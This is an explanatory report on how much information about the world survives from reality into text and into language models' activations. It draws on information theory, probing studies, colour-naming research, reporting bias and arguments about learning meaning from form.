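# Whether language models' internal representations preserve the world features that language encodes

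## From the world to text to a model's activations

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text by training on human writing. Most of that writing describes the world, including cities, prices, illnesses and what happens to a dropped glass. A model with no sensors can answer questions about cities and glasses, so it must have learned some information about them from the text. Researchers disagree about how much information models learn this way and how far they can reason with it.

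People describe the state of the world (S) in text (T), and a model trained on text computes a representation (R) of each input, meaning a pattern of numbers that its later steps can use. This gives the chain S → T → R. A world feature is a property or relation of things outside the text, such as a city's latitude, an object's colour or what causes what. Some world features are lost when people put the world into words, because nobody writes everything down. Others are lost during training, because a model has no room for everything in its training text.

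### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part I*, give the example of "metaphysics", which OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 split into "met", "aph" and "ysics". During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The cat is on the", a good model gives "mat" a high probability. The training procedure compares the prediction with the actual next token and slightly changes the model's parameters, its billions of adjustable numbers, to reduce the error. It repeats this billions of times. Training rewards accuracy about cats only where it helps the model predict the next token.

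A language model turns each token of its input into a vector, or list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers to produce a prediction. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from other tokens to each vector, so the vector for "it" can take on information about the noun that "it" refers to. A small network then transforms each vector separately. The numbers at these intermediate stages are called activations, and the representations discussed in this report are activations. The model computes new ones for every prompt, using parameters that stay fixed after training.

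Static word embeddings are an older and much simpler technique. They give each word one fixed vector, computed from the words that occur near it, so "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. These vectors still have a surprising amount of structure. Millière and Buckner recount that in Word2Vec, a 2013 system, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", was close to the vector for "queen". Static embeddings are therefore a useful baseline. If they already contain a world feature, finding it in a large model is weak evidence that the model's additional processing produced it.

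### Where information drops out

Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, illustrate the first loss with an example from insurance. A loss triangle is a table that tracks how the claims from each year grow over time. An analyst might summarize one as "loss development was adverse". A reader can learn from this sentence whether development was adverse, but can't recover the figures in the table. They therefore define fidelity relative to a family of questions, where a description is faithful for a question if it determines the answer. This definition is a good one, but their larger conclusions need some care because all three have ties to a company, Duo Dimensio, and their paper argues for a rival kind of model.

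The loss also makes it hard to work backwards from text to the world. Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why We Need World Models for AGI* that different states of the world can produce similar sentences, so the words don't fully determine the state, and that more text of the same sort may not help. People also leave things out in systematic ways. They pick words that are short and good enough for the listener, and they seldom mention what everybody knows, which contributes to what researchers call reporting bias.

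The second loss occurs partly because models have limited storage capacity. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn and can only be memorised. Memorisation levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Other estimates collected in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) range from 2 to 4 bits. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and a training text of 15 trillion tokens, about 7 terabytes on disk. At 3.6 bits each, its parameters could hold about 3.6 gigabytes, roughly one two-thousandth of the text. The 3.6-bit estimate comes from smaller models, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the comparison overstates the loss because ordinary text is repetitive and compresses well. But text doesn't compress two-thousandfold, so the model must still lose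 much of the information in it.

Which information a model discards depends on its training objective. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) describes training as lossy compression, which shortens a description by keeping only what serves a purpose. An MP3 file, for example, drops frequencies that people can't hear. For a language model, the purpose is predicting the text that follows. The paper uses the information bottleneck, which formalizes the trade-off between how short a description is and how much information it carries about a chosen target. Conklin and colleagues followed OLMo2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, through its training. Its representations first gained information about the coming text, then lost information about the input while approaching the theoretical limit of this trade-off. Most of these measurements are coarse because they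 treat the input and output one token at a time. Still, they suggest that training favors keeping world features that help predict words and creates no pressure to keep features that never affect the wording.

Another result seems to contradict this, because it suggests that the step from prompt to activations loses no information. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost never produce the same activations in models with the standard design. They found no such collisions in billions of comparisons on six models, and they built an algorithm that reconstructs the exact prompt from the activations.

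Both results can be true because they rest on different comparisons. Nikolaou and colleagues compare exact vectors, so a minute difference is enough to tell two prompts apart. The estimate in Conklin and colleagues groups vectors by their rough direction and treats near neighbours as much the same. Also, a perfect record of the prompt does not restore a fact from the training text that the parameters failed to keep. The loss in the second step therefore concerns what a model retains from training and how easily its later layers can access the information in the prompt.

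### The data-processing inequality

A short theorem puts a ceiling on the whole chain. The mutual information I(S;T) is the number of bits by which knowing the text reduces one's uncertainty about the world. If the model has contact with the world only through the text, then

I(S;R) ≤ I(S;T).

By the data-processing inequality, the result of processing a text cannot contain more information about the world than the text itself.

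Suppose a key is in one of four equally likely drawers, two in the top row and two in the bottom row. Identifying the drawer takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Somebody leaves a note about where the key is, but can only write "top" or "bottom". The note fully identifies the row but leaves two possible drawers, or log₂ 2 = 1 bit of uncertainty, so it supplies 2 − 1 = 1 bit. A learner that has only the note can therefore get at most 1 bit about the key's location and open the right drawer at most half the time. A learner that confuses the two words gets less information. A million such notes about other keys would not help, because none of them mentions left or right.

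Vandeventer and colleagues turn the theorem into a minimum error rate. If a question has m possible answers and the description leaves η bits of uncertainty about the answer, any model built on the description errs with probability at least (η − 1) / log₂(m − 1). Because this bound doesn't depend on model size or compute, they conclude that scale cannot repair the loss. This is mathematically correct, but the bound is rather weak. For the four drawers, it gives a minimum error of zero, when the true minimum is one half.

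The more serious problem is that the theorem does not give the size of η for a real body of text and a real question. One sentence about a loss triangle omits the table, but another document may contain it, or a user can paste it into the prompt. Vandeventer and colleagues accept that pasting is possible for small tasks, but reply that the model still processes the numbers in ways it learned from prose, and that a large organisation's records don't fit into a prompt. These replies are reasonable, but they are claims about particular models and records, and the inequality does not support them.

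The ceiling also changes when the learner has another source of information. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) uses a version of the inequality that counts background information as part of the input. For example, someone who knows that the key's owner always uses the left-hand drawers can use the note to find the key at once. The strongest models of 2026 have another source because they learn from images as well as text, and GPT-4V already accepted images in 2023. Images provide a second path from S to R that doesn't go through text, so the ceiling becomes the information in text and images together. The chain S → T → R therefore holds strictly only for text-only models. Even for those models, T has to include the prompt and the rankings of answers that people supply when developers refine a chat model.

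The inequality also measures only the amount of information, not the computation needed to extract it. A table of distances between towns fixes a map of those towns, apart from rotation and mirror reversal, yet hardly anyone could read the map off the table. Computing the map adds no information in the theorem's sense, but it makes the information in the table far more useful. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, and by that measure computation can create information. One of its examples is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follows a few simple rules. An observer with unlimited computing power could simulate every cell, but a limited one does better to learn the moving shapes that emerge, which appear nowhere in the rules. A language model is also a limited observer,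 so the inequality leaves it plenty of room to make explicit what the text only implies.

### Reading a feature from activations

Ease of extraction is also why a model's activations are interesting to study. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied the inequality to BERT, a Google language model from 2018. If every sentence has its own distinct activations, then the activations contain exactly as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence does. That makes it trivial to ask whether the information is present, so the real question is whether it has become easier to extract. Pimentel and colleagues left a proper definition of "easier" to others.

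Researchers usually test for a feature with a probe, a simple predictor trained to read the feature from a model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation vector by a weight and adds up the results. To test for latitude, a researcher feeds city names to the model, records the activations, fits the weights on some of the cities and then predicts the latitudes of the rest. If the predictions for the unseen cities are good, latitude is decodable. Researchers favor linear probes because they can do very little computation themselves, so a linear probe's success suggests that the model had already represented the feature in a convenient form. Pimentel and colleagues disagree with this preference, arguing that someone who wants to know how much information the activations contain should use the most powerful probe available.

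For quantities such as latitude, researchers score a probe by R², the share of the quantity's variance that the predictions explain:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean).

If four cities lie at latitudes 10, 20, 30 and 40, their mean latitude is 25, and the squared distances from it add up to 500. A probe that predicts 15, 20, 30 and 35 has squared errors that add up to 50, so its R² is 1 − 50/500, or 0.9. Perfect predictions give an R² of 1, and guessing 25 for every city gives 0. A probe that reverses the order, predicting 40, 30, 20 and 10, has squared errors that add up to 2,000 and an R² of −3. The best-known probes of this kind predict where places lie and when events happened.

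### Three senses of "preserved"

A good R² on unseen cities shows that latitude can be decoded from the model's activations. The claim that the model "knows" where the cities are, which people often go on to make, is stronger. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, illustrate the difference with block letters thrown into a pond. With good enough instruments, someone could work out the word from the ripples, even though the pond doesn't use that information.

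Suppose a probe correctly decodes the latitudes of Rome and Oslo from a model's activations. A researcher alters the activations for Rome so that the probe decodes 70 degrees north, then asks the model which city is further north. If the model switches its answer from Oslo to Rome, it uses the latitude, because altering the representation changes the output as a change in the feature should. If the answer stays the same, the latitude was decodable but the model didn't use it for this question. It may have learned the comparison from a sentence in its training text.

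Information that a probe can read from a model's activations does not always determine the model's output. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a task with about fifty candidate answers. When the model answered wrongly, a linear probe on its last layer still identified the right answer 74 per cent of the time, against about 2 per cent by chance. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a true-or-false probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small Google model from 2024, by splitting the activations into many components and switching some of them off. Removing components that both the probe and the model relied on flipped up to 27 per cent of the model's outputs. Removing the same number of components that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random ones flipped 1 per cent. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and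 colleagues (2026) also caution against inferring too much from the presence of information in a network.

A feature can also be decodable and used by the model, yet not be enough for a given kind of reasoning. One example is counterfactual reasoning, which is about what would have happened in the same case if one thing had been different. If Rome were at Oslo's latitude, its shortest day would last about six hours instead of about nine. To work this out, the same model would need both the latitude and the rule that relates latitude to day length. It could get every north-south comparison right and still lack that rule.

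## What language keeps and leaves out when it describes the world

Between the world and a language model, information is first lost when people put what they see and know into words. Their vocabulary limits the distinctions they can express, and their habits determine which of those they mention. Linguists were studying both limits long before large language models appeared. Much of their work used colours, because researchers can measure a colour without relying on its name.

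### A vocabulary as lossy compression

Suppose the temperature in a town is a whole number from 0 to 7 degrees, with all eight values equally likely. An exact report takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A language with only two words, "cold" for 0 to 3 and "warm" for 4 to 7, uses log₂ 2 = 1 bit. When a listener hears "cold", the best guess is 1.5, the average of the temperatures it covers. That guess will be off by 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 or 1.5 degrees, so the mean squared error is (2.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 2.25) / 4 = 1.25. The error is the same for "warm", where the best guess is 5.5.

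A language with four words, one for each pair of neighbouring temperatures, uses 2 bits. Every guess is off by half a degree, so the mean squared error is 0.25. A listener who hears nothing would guess 3.5, with a mean squared error of 5.25. The first bit removes 4 units of this error, the second removes 1, and the third removes the last 0.25. Each extra bit doubles the number of words speakers have to learn but removes less error than the one before. It therefore makes sense for a language to stop well short of full precision.

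How good a vocabulary is depends on the question it is used to answer, as in the earlier example of the loss triangle, and not just on the number of bits. Another language might have one word for 0, 1, 6 and 7 and a second word for 2, 3, 4 and 5. This also uses 1 bit, but the best guess is 3.5 whichever word the listener hears, so the error stays at 5.25 and the words don't help the listener estimate the temperature. However, the listener can always tell from them whether the temperature is extreme, which "cold" and "warm" give no information about.

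### The information bottleneck

Squared error works for temperatures, but colours and animals don't lie on a single numerical scale. The information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced in 1999, avoids this problem by measuring both the cost and the benefit of a vocabulary in bits. For words, the best vocabulary is the one that makes this quantity as small as possible:

F = I(M;W) − β · I(W;U)

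- U is the thing itself, such as the exact colour of a particular object.
- M is the speaker's meaning. Perception is imprecise, so M is a spread of probability over similar colours, and not a single exact colour.
- W is the word that the speaker chooses.
- I(M;W) is the complexity of the vocabulary, the number of bits that the word carries about the speaker's meaning. It is low when a few words cover many meanings.
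- I(W;U) is the accuracy, the number of bits that the word gives an ideal listener about the actual colour.
- β sets how much a bit of accuracy is worth compared with a bit of complexity.

The difference between M and U matters if the speaker in the temperature example has a blurred thermometer. When it shows 0 or 1, the true temperature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the same goes for 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 6 and 7. "Cold" and "warm" require 1 bit and convey 1 bit, because the blur never crosses the boundary between 3 and 4. A word for even readings and a word for odd readings would also require 1 bit, but they would convey 0 bits, because the true temperature is just as likely to be odd as even when the speaker reports an even reading. With β at 1.1, F is 1 − 1.1 = −0.1 for "cold" and "warm", 1 for the even and odd words, and 0 for a language that uses one word for everything. Since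 lower is better, the objective favors words that group things a speaker could confuse with each other, without anyone having to specify in advance which groupings are natural.

β has to be greater than 1 because of the data-processing inequality from the previous section. A word cannot carry more information about the actual colour than about the speaker's meaning, so I(W;U) ≤ I(M;W). If β is 1 or less, no vocabulary can do better than using a single word for everything. As β rises, larger vocabularies become worth the added complexity.

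### How close colour names come to the limit

*Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) tested whether real languages come close to minimising F. Its main data came from the World Color Survey, which covers 110 unwritten languages of non-industrialised societies. An average of 24 speakers per language named 330 colour chips, shown one at a time (*Methodology for using a Bayesian nonparametric model to uncover universal patterns*). The study also used English data for the same chips.

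They represented each chip as a probability distribution over colours in a standard model of colour vision, where the distance between two nearby colours corresponds to how different they look. They used the naming data to estimate how often speakers need to talk about each colour. They then computed the best possible vocabulary for each value of β. On a graph of accuracy against complexity, these vocabularies form a curve, and no language can lie above it.

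All the languages lay close to the curve. Their average loss of efficiency was 0.18, where 0 would be optimal. Under an older theory, which measured complexity by counting colour terms, the average loss was 0.70. The best-fitting β was about 1.03, so accuracy counts for only slightly more than simplicity. The optimal vocabularies also looked like the real ones, with fuzzy boundaries between categories and some colours with no agreed name. As β increases, the optimal vocabularies gain categories one after another, in roughly the order that Berlin and Kay proposed in 1969: dark and light, then red, then green and yellow, then blue.

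Zaslavsky and colleagues tested whether any sensible vocabulary might come close to the curve by making 39 artificial variants of each language, shifting its whole pattern of names around the range of hues. Ninety-three per cent of the languages came closer to the curve than all of their variants, and the rest came closer than most of theirs. This is the most convincing result in the study, because the variants have as many words as the real language and differ only in where the categories fall.

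Other objections are harder to dismiss. The estimate of how often people talk about each colour came from the same kind of data that the theory was supposed to explain. Zaslavsky and colleagues guarded against this by testing the theory on languages left out of the estimate. When they also tried treating all colours as equally common, the loss rose only to 0.24, but the mismatch between real and optimal vocabularies more than doubled, from 0.18 to 0.39. The finding that colour names are efficient is therefore fairly robust, but their close resemblance to the optimal vocabularies depends on the estimate. The theory also wrongly predicts that yellow should emerge before black, white and red. The simplest languages have words for black, white and red but no dominant yellow category. *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) notes that the result assumes listeners interpret every word in the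 statistically optimal way, which real listeners may not do.

Pooling many speakers' words also hides gaps in individual vocabularies. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* reports that Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, shown 23 coloured tiles, named only 49 per cent of them on average. "Don't know" was the most common response, and speakers used about eight different terms per tile. Yet when one person gave several tiles the same name, those tiles fell within a single category familiar from other languages 74 per cent of the time. The group as a whole had words for all the familiar categories, although no individual did. A text by one Hadza speaker would therefore omit colour distinctions that a collection of texts by many speakers might contain.

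Later work has mostly supported the efficiency result. In 2022, *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* replicated it and also found that languages cluster towards the simple end of the curve. Researchers have applied the same analysis outside colour. The review *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) lists near-optimal results for names of containers and animals, pronouns, and grammatical markers of number, tense and evidentiality (the source of a speaker's information). *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) adds work on demonstratives such as "this" and "that".

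Several groups have used simulations to investigate how colour names became near-optimal. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) had pairs of networks play a game in which one had to tell the other which colour it saw. The networks developed names about as efficient as human ones, so the effect doesn't require human biology. It did depend on the networks having to use separate symbols instead of continuous signals. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) found that names became both efficient and similar to human ones when networks communicated and also passed their language on to new learners. Either process alone gave less clear results.

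A text that uses colour words well will therefore usually preserve an object's broad colour category but lose its exact shade, just as "cold" and "warm" lose the exact temperature. But in all the studies of human speakers, a researcher showed people a colour and asked them to name it. Most writers are not asked to name colours, and they often leave them out.

### Reporting bias

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) introduced the term "reporting bias" for the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. They counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, compared with 725,000 for "breathed". "Was late" outnumbered "was on time" by 15 to 1. Phrases such as "my eyes" were about 390 times as common as phrases such as "my spleen", although nearly everybody has both.

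Traffic accidents allow a comparison with official figures:

| Vehicle | Crashes in the United States, 2006 | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because the web text also mentions crashes in other countries and years, but those extra mentions are far too few to explain a ratio of about 18,000 to 1 between aeroplanes and cars. Anyone who estimated the danger of travel by counting mentions would get it badly wrong.

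Gordon and Van Durme trace the bias to two habits. Speakers leave out what the listener already knows or can infer, which the philosopher Paul Grice described as a rule of conversation in 1975. They also talk about what interests people, so rarity alone doesn't determine what they mention. People reporting a forest fire will mention the deaths it caused even if nobody finds them surprising, while hardly anyone mentions an unusual scratch on an arm.

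Colour gives a cleaner test, because researchers can compare text with what people say when asked directly. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, asked online workers how often 521 common objects come in each of eleven colours. They compared the ratings with Google's corpus of digitised books, where "green banana" is more than four times as frequent as "yellow banana". Writers mention colour most often when the reader couldn't have guessed it. They put a colour word before the object's name in 5.6 per cent of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and in 20.3 per cent of mentions of objects that can be almost any colour, such as cars.

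Paik and colleagues found this bias in the language models they tested, GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT. The models' predictions of an object's colours had an average correlation of about 0.63 with the counts from the books and only 0.40 to 0.43 with human judgments. Paik and colleagues concluded that reporting bias inherently limits models trained on text alone. That was reasonable given the evidence in 2021, but the models were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

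### Do larger models or larger corpora correct the bias?

In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with much larger models. For objects with one typical colour, choosing the colour word that most often precedes the object's name in the books gives the right answer 44 per cent of the time. With five worked examples in the prompt, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 reached 82 per cent and Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM reached 81 per cent. As these models grew, their predictions moved closer to human judgments, while the predictions' correlation with the book counts levelled off or fell.

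This undermines the claim that text-only training has a fixed limit here, at least for typical colours. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger models might use longer passages that describe the usual colour, or might learn that a word such as "most" signals the normal case. Either way, the information was in the text, but not in the short word sequences that earlier researchers had counted. Liu and colleagues add that the models' real training text may differ from the books, but they doubt that this could explain so large an improvement.

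A larger corpus helps less if people keep leaving out the same things. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied image captions, which they could compare with the pictures. They searched LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned images from the web, for words about position, number, negation and time, then checked samples by hand. They estimate that 0.1 per cent of the captions describe a spatial relation such as "left of", 1.7 per cent give a count, 0.1 per cent contain a relevant negation and 0.2 per cent describe what comes before or after. The word "black" alone appears in 3.2 per cent. A person who photographs a cat beside a dog usually writes "a cat and a dog", because the reader has no reason to care which is on the left.

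Kamath and colleagues also tested models trained on such captions and found them weak at the same four skills. Enlarging the OpenCLIP models or their training sets helped too little. The models handle both images and text, and most date from 2024 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about text-only models or the strongest systems of 2026. The shortage in the captions is better established, and it has more to do with the writers' aims than with English. Adding translated captions from other languages didn't help the models, but annotators produced two to three times as much counting and spatial language for the same pictures when they followed the instructions for two newer datasets instead of an older set of instructions.

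Reporting bias covers two different problems. In the first, the text contains a fact but makes the exception look normal, as when writers mention a banana's color more often if it is green than if it is yellow. A large enough model can learn to correct for this. In the second, nobody records the fact. If the captions omit which side of the dog the cat stood on, a model can't learn it from them, however long it trains.

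### What text carries without stating it

Text may imply facts that nobody states outright. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "both my legs hurt" presupposes that people normally have two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually do break. Writing that a tree had no branches suggests that most trees have them. A reader can recover ordinary facts from the way people mark exceptions, though Gordon and Van Durme regard such cues as only a partial remedy for what people leave unstated.

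Facts can also leave traces across thousands of sentences, none of which implies them. Louwerse and Zwaan showed this with geography in *Language Encodes Geographical Information* (2009). They analyzed how newspapers used the names of the 50 largest cities in the United States, using latent semantic analysis, a technique that predates modern neural language models. It produces static word embeddings, in which two cities count as similar if their names appear in similar contexts. They computed the similarity of every pair of cities, then used multidimensional scaling to place the cities on a plane with similar ones close together. The positions correlated with the cities' real longitudes and latitudes. A simpler count of how often the city names occur near each other gave the same result.

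The method works because people who write about a city also tend to write about its neighbours, its region and its weather, so the newspapers did not need to print coordinates. The results correlate only roughly with the map, but they show that word statistics contain some geography before any neural network has processed them.

### What people born blind know about appearance

People blind from birth cannot learn about colour by looking, so studying them tests what humans can learn about it without sight. Kim, Elli and Bedny compared 20 adults blind from birth with two groups of sighted adults in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019). The participants ordered animals by size and height and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted groups agreed substantially, though imperfectly, on everything except colour.

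This is surprising, because colour was the feature that sighted people found easiest to put into words. If blind people learned mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have known colour best. Kim, Elli and Bedny argue that blind people instead infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Someone who knows that bats are flying mammals can infer that they have fur and are shaped somewhat like birds. Kind and habitat are poorer guides to colour, since closely related animals can differ in it.

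Two replies in the same journal questioned how much this tells us about language. Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan argued in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge* (2019) that the statistics of word use contain information about appearance, so blind people could learn from how animal names occur in speech as well as from explicit descriptions. Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis argued in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors* (2019) that ordinary language is a poor source for the colours in particular. Their objection fits well with reporting bias, since people who can easily name an elephant's colour don't necessarily mention it often.

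Kim, Elli and Bedny answered that both people and statistical models need inference to learn about appearance from language. The two sides are closer than the exchange suggests, since word statistics could supply the evidence from which a blind person or a model infers appearance. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. It also doesn't test learning from text alone, because blind people can touch a cat or a toy elephant and ask questions when a description puzzles them.

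A later study, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021), clarifies the role of inference. Its blind participants had learned the general pattern of how colours vary better than the colours of individual things. They were less likely than sighted participants to say that bananas are yellow, but both groups expected two bananas to share a colour and two cars to differ, and gave similar explanations of why things have the colours they do.

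### Which features survive the step into words

The evidence is strongest for categories. The colour studies measured how well vocabularies separate regions of colour, and researchers have extended the approach to several other domains. However, categories vary between communities. In the essay *Language models and the ineffable*, Trott notes that English speakers agree much less on the names of smells than on the names of things they see. Speakers among the Jahai, who are hunter-gatherers, name smells as consistently as the things they see. A model trained only on English may therefore lose distinctions that another language would have kept.

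Lasting relations between named things, such as the distance between two cities, affect many texts and leave measurable traces in them. A temporary arrangement of objects in a room affects at most the few sentences written about that room, and the caption counts suggest that even those usually leave the arrangement out.

The claim that language preserves causes well rests mostly on argument. Gordon and Van Durme found it hard to count outcomes such as a dropped glass breaking, because writers often spread a cause and its effect over several sentences. But language can preserve explicit rules very well, though few processes outside games have a complete set of written rules. Alaswad and colleagues wrote the rules of a game, FLUX, entirely in ordinary language and then turned them into a working simulator. Programs that trained in the simulator won about 79 per cent of their games, while language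 models that worked from the text won about 11 per cent. The comparison favours the programs, since they had trained on this game, but the simulator could not have worked unless the text specified how the game changes from move to move.

The information a text preserves depends on why somebody wrote it. Captions seldom give exact quantities, even simple counts, but recipes, timetables and scientific papers are full of numbers.

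The evidence on shape is mixed. Kim, Elli and Bedny found that people can learn a good deal about the general shape of animals without sight. Trott argues that it is nearly impossible to describe a face well enough for a stranger to recognise it, which seems right but is an observation from experience rather than a measurement. The evidence on movement is weaker still. Kamath and colleagues measured how seldom captions describe what happens next. A caption for a photograph of a boy throwing a ball, for example, will rarely add that the ball then falls. But those captions describe still images, and neither the caption counts nor the studies of blind speakers show how much ordinary prose preserves about the speed or path of a moving object.

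## Whether text alone can determine the features of the world

Louwerse and Zwaan found a rough map of the United States in how newspapers use city names. A sceptic can accept this and still deny that any amount of text connects the word "Chicago" to the city. The best-known argument for this view is about meaning, but it also implies a limit on what a model could learn about the world from text.

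### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict one islander's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in that person's place.

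The octopus handles small talk well. Then the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments. The octopus can reply "Cool idea, great job!", because similar messages got that reply before, but it couldn't build the catapult, since it doesn't know what "coconut" and "rope" refer to. Finally, a bear chases the islander, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus can't give a useful answer.

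The argument behind the story has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between words and something outside language, chiefly what a speaker intends to communicate.
2. A language model trains only on form, such as marks on a page.
3. Form alone doesn't carry enough signal for a learner to work out how it relates to something else.

It follows that a language model can't learn meaning.

Bender and Koller's definition of meaning is open to dispute, and the main reply to their paper rejects it. But the definition matters less to whether a model preserves world features, because a model could preserve the relative positions of a thousand cities without understanding anyone's communicative intentions.

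The premise about training data is true of a model that only predicts text, which is how Bender and Koller define a language model. They accept that extra data can change the conclusion. For example, some datasets label whether one sentence in a pair follows from the other, and computer code often comes with tests that give the expected result. Current chat models also learn from images and human ratings, so the argument doesn't apply to them as stated.

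Most of the disagreement is about whether the form of language carries enough information. Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, but never on the output of any program. Asking it to run a program would be absurd, they say, because nothing in its training connected code to results. They say it would be just as absurd to ask a model trained on English text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs how many dogs in a picture are jumping.

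Bender and Koller don't think more text would help the octopus, because people keep having new things to say and it would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This is the weakest step in their argument, because it assumes that memorising is the only alternative to understanding. Millière and Buckner discuss a similar machine, which the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981 and which looks up every answer in a vast store. They argue that language models can do more than this, because the models also combine patterns from their training text into new outputs.

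The bear example is also less convincing than the coconut example. When Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chat models give sensible advice because people have written a lot about bears. But a system without senses can't pick a coconut out of a row of objects, however much it has read about coconuts.

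### What a learner can recover from assertions

Tests in computer code allow a more exact version of the question. A line such as "assert 2 + 2 == 4" states that two expressions have the same value, and programmers seldom leave false assertions in their code. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) examines what a learner could recover from such statements alone. The learner can query an oracle that truthfully answers whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context. Ordinary text is less helpful because a learner can't choose what people write.

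The answer depends on whether the language is strongly transparent, which means that each expression has the same value wherever it is valid. "2 + 2" meets this condition, but the variable x and the pronoun "she" don't. Merrill and colleagues proved that, for strongly transparent languages, a learner can always work out which expressions have equal values. The learner lists all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first. For each expression, it goes down the list until an oracle reports that a string has the same value, then records that string's position. The search stops at "4" for both "2 + 2" and "3 + 1", so they get the same number.

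That number is only a label, since a learner with a differently ordered list would assign another one, and neither label has any connection to four apples. The learner recovers the pattern of sameness and difference among expressions, but not what they refer to.

For languages that aren't strongly transparent, even this can be impossible. Merrill and colleagues describe a family of short programs that check whether a number n is less than a hidden value M, which may be any whole number or infinity. The learner can pick an n and ask whether it passes the check. Suppose it tries 3, 50 and 1,000 and gets "yes" each time. M could be infinite, or it could be 1,001. However many questions the learner asks, some finite M will fit all the answers, so no procedure works for the whole family.

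They take this as evidence of a fundamental limit on models that learn from text alone, though they prove nothing about natural language. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because someone who could only run the program and watch its output would be just as uncertain about M. The difficulty comes from having finitely many observations, whether or not they are text. The standard also allows no errors. If n can't exceed a million, about 20 well-chosen questions are enough to find where the answers change.

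Transparency seems to matter in practice. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022), a follow-up, trained models on formulas from propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". It reports that models trained on a strongly transparent version could reliably evaluate formulas and compare their values. This ability dropped substantially when the researchers removed the transparency and kept everything else the same. They found a similar difficulty in natural language.

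### Entailment from cooperative writers

Text contains more than statements of equality, because people choose their sentences for reasons. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that entailment relations can be determined from the probabilities of texts, given certain assumptions about the writers.

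In the simplest case, writers pick at random from the sentences they believe. Suppose half of a group of cat owners have one cat and half have two. Each writes two sentences, choosing each time from whichever of these are true: "I have a cat" and "I have two cats". Owners of one cat can only write "I have a cat" twice. Owners of two cats write each of the four possible pairs a quarter of the time. This gives the following probabilities for the whole group:

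| First sentence | Second sentence | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| I have two cats | I have a cat | 1/8 |
| I have two cats | I have two cats | 1/8 |
| I have a cat | I have two cats | 1/8 |
| I have a cat | I have a cat | 5/8 |

After "I have two cats", the writers are as likely to add "I have a cat" as to repeat the first sentence. By the theorem, this equality holds exactly when the first sentence entails the second. After "I have a cat", they are much less likely to add "I have two cats" than to repeat the first sentence, so "I have a cat" does not entail "I have two cats". Someone who had never seen a cat could work this out by counting how often these pairs of sentences occur in the text.

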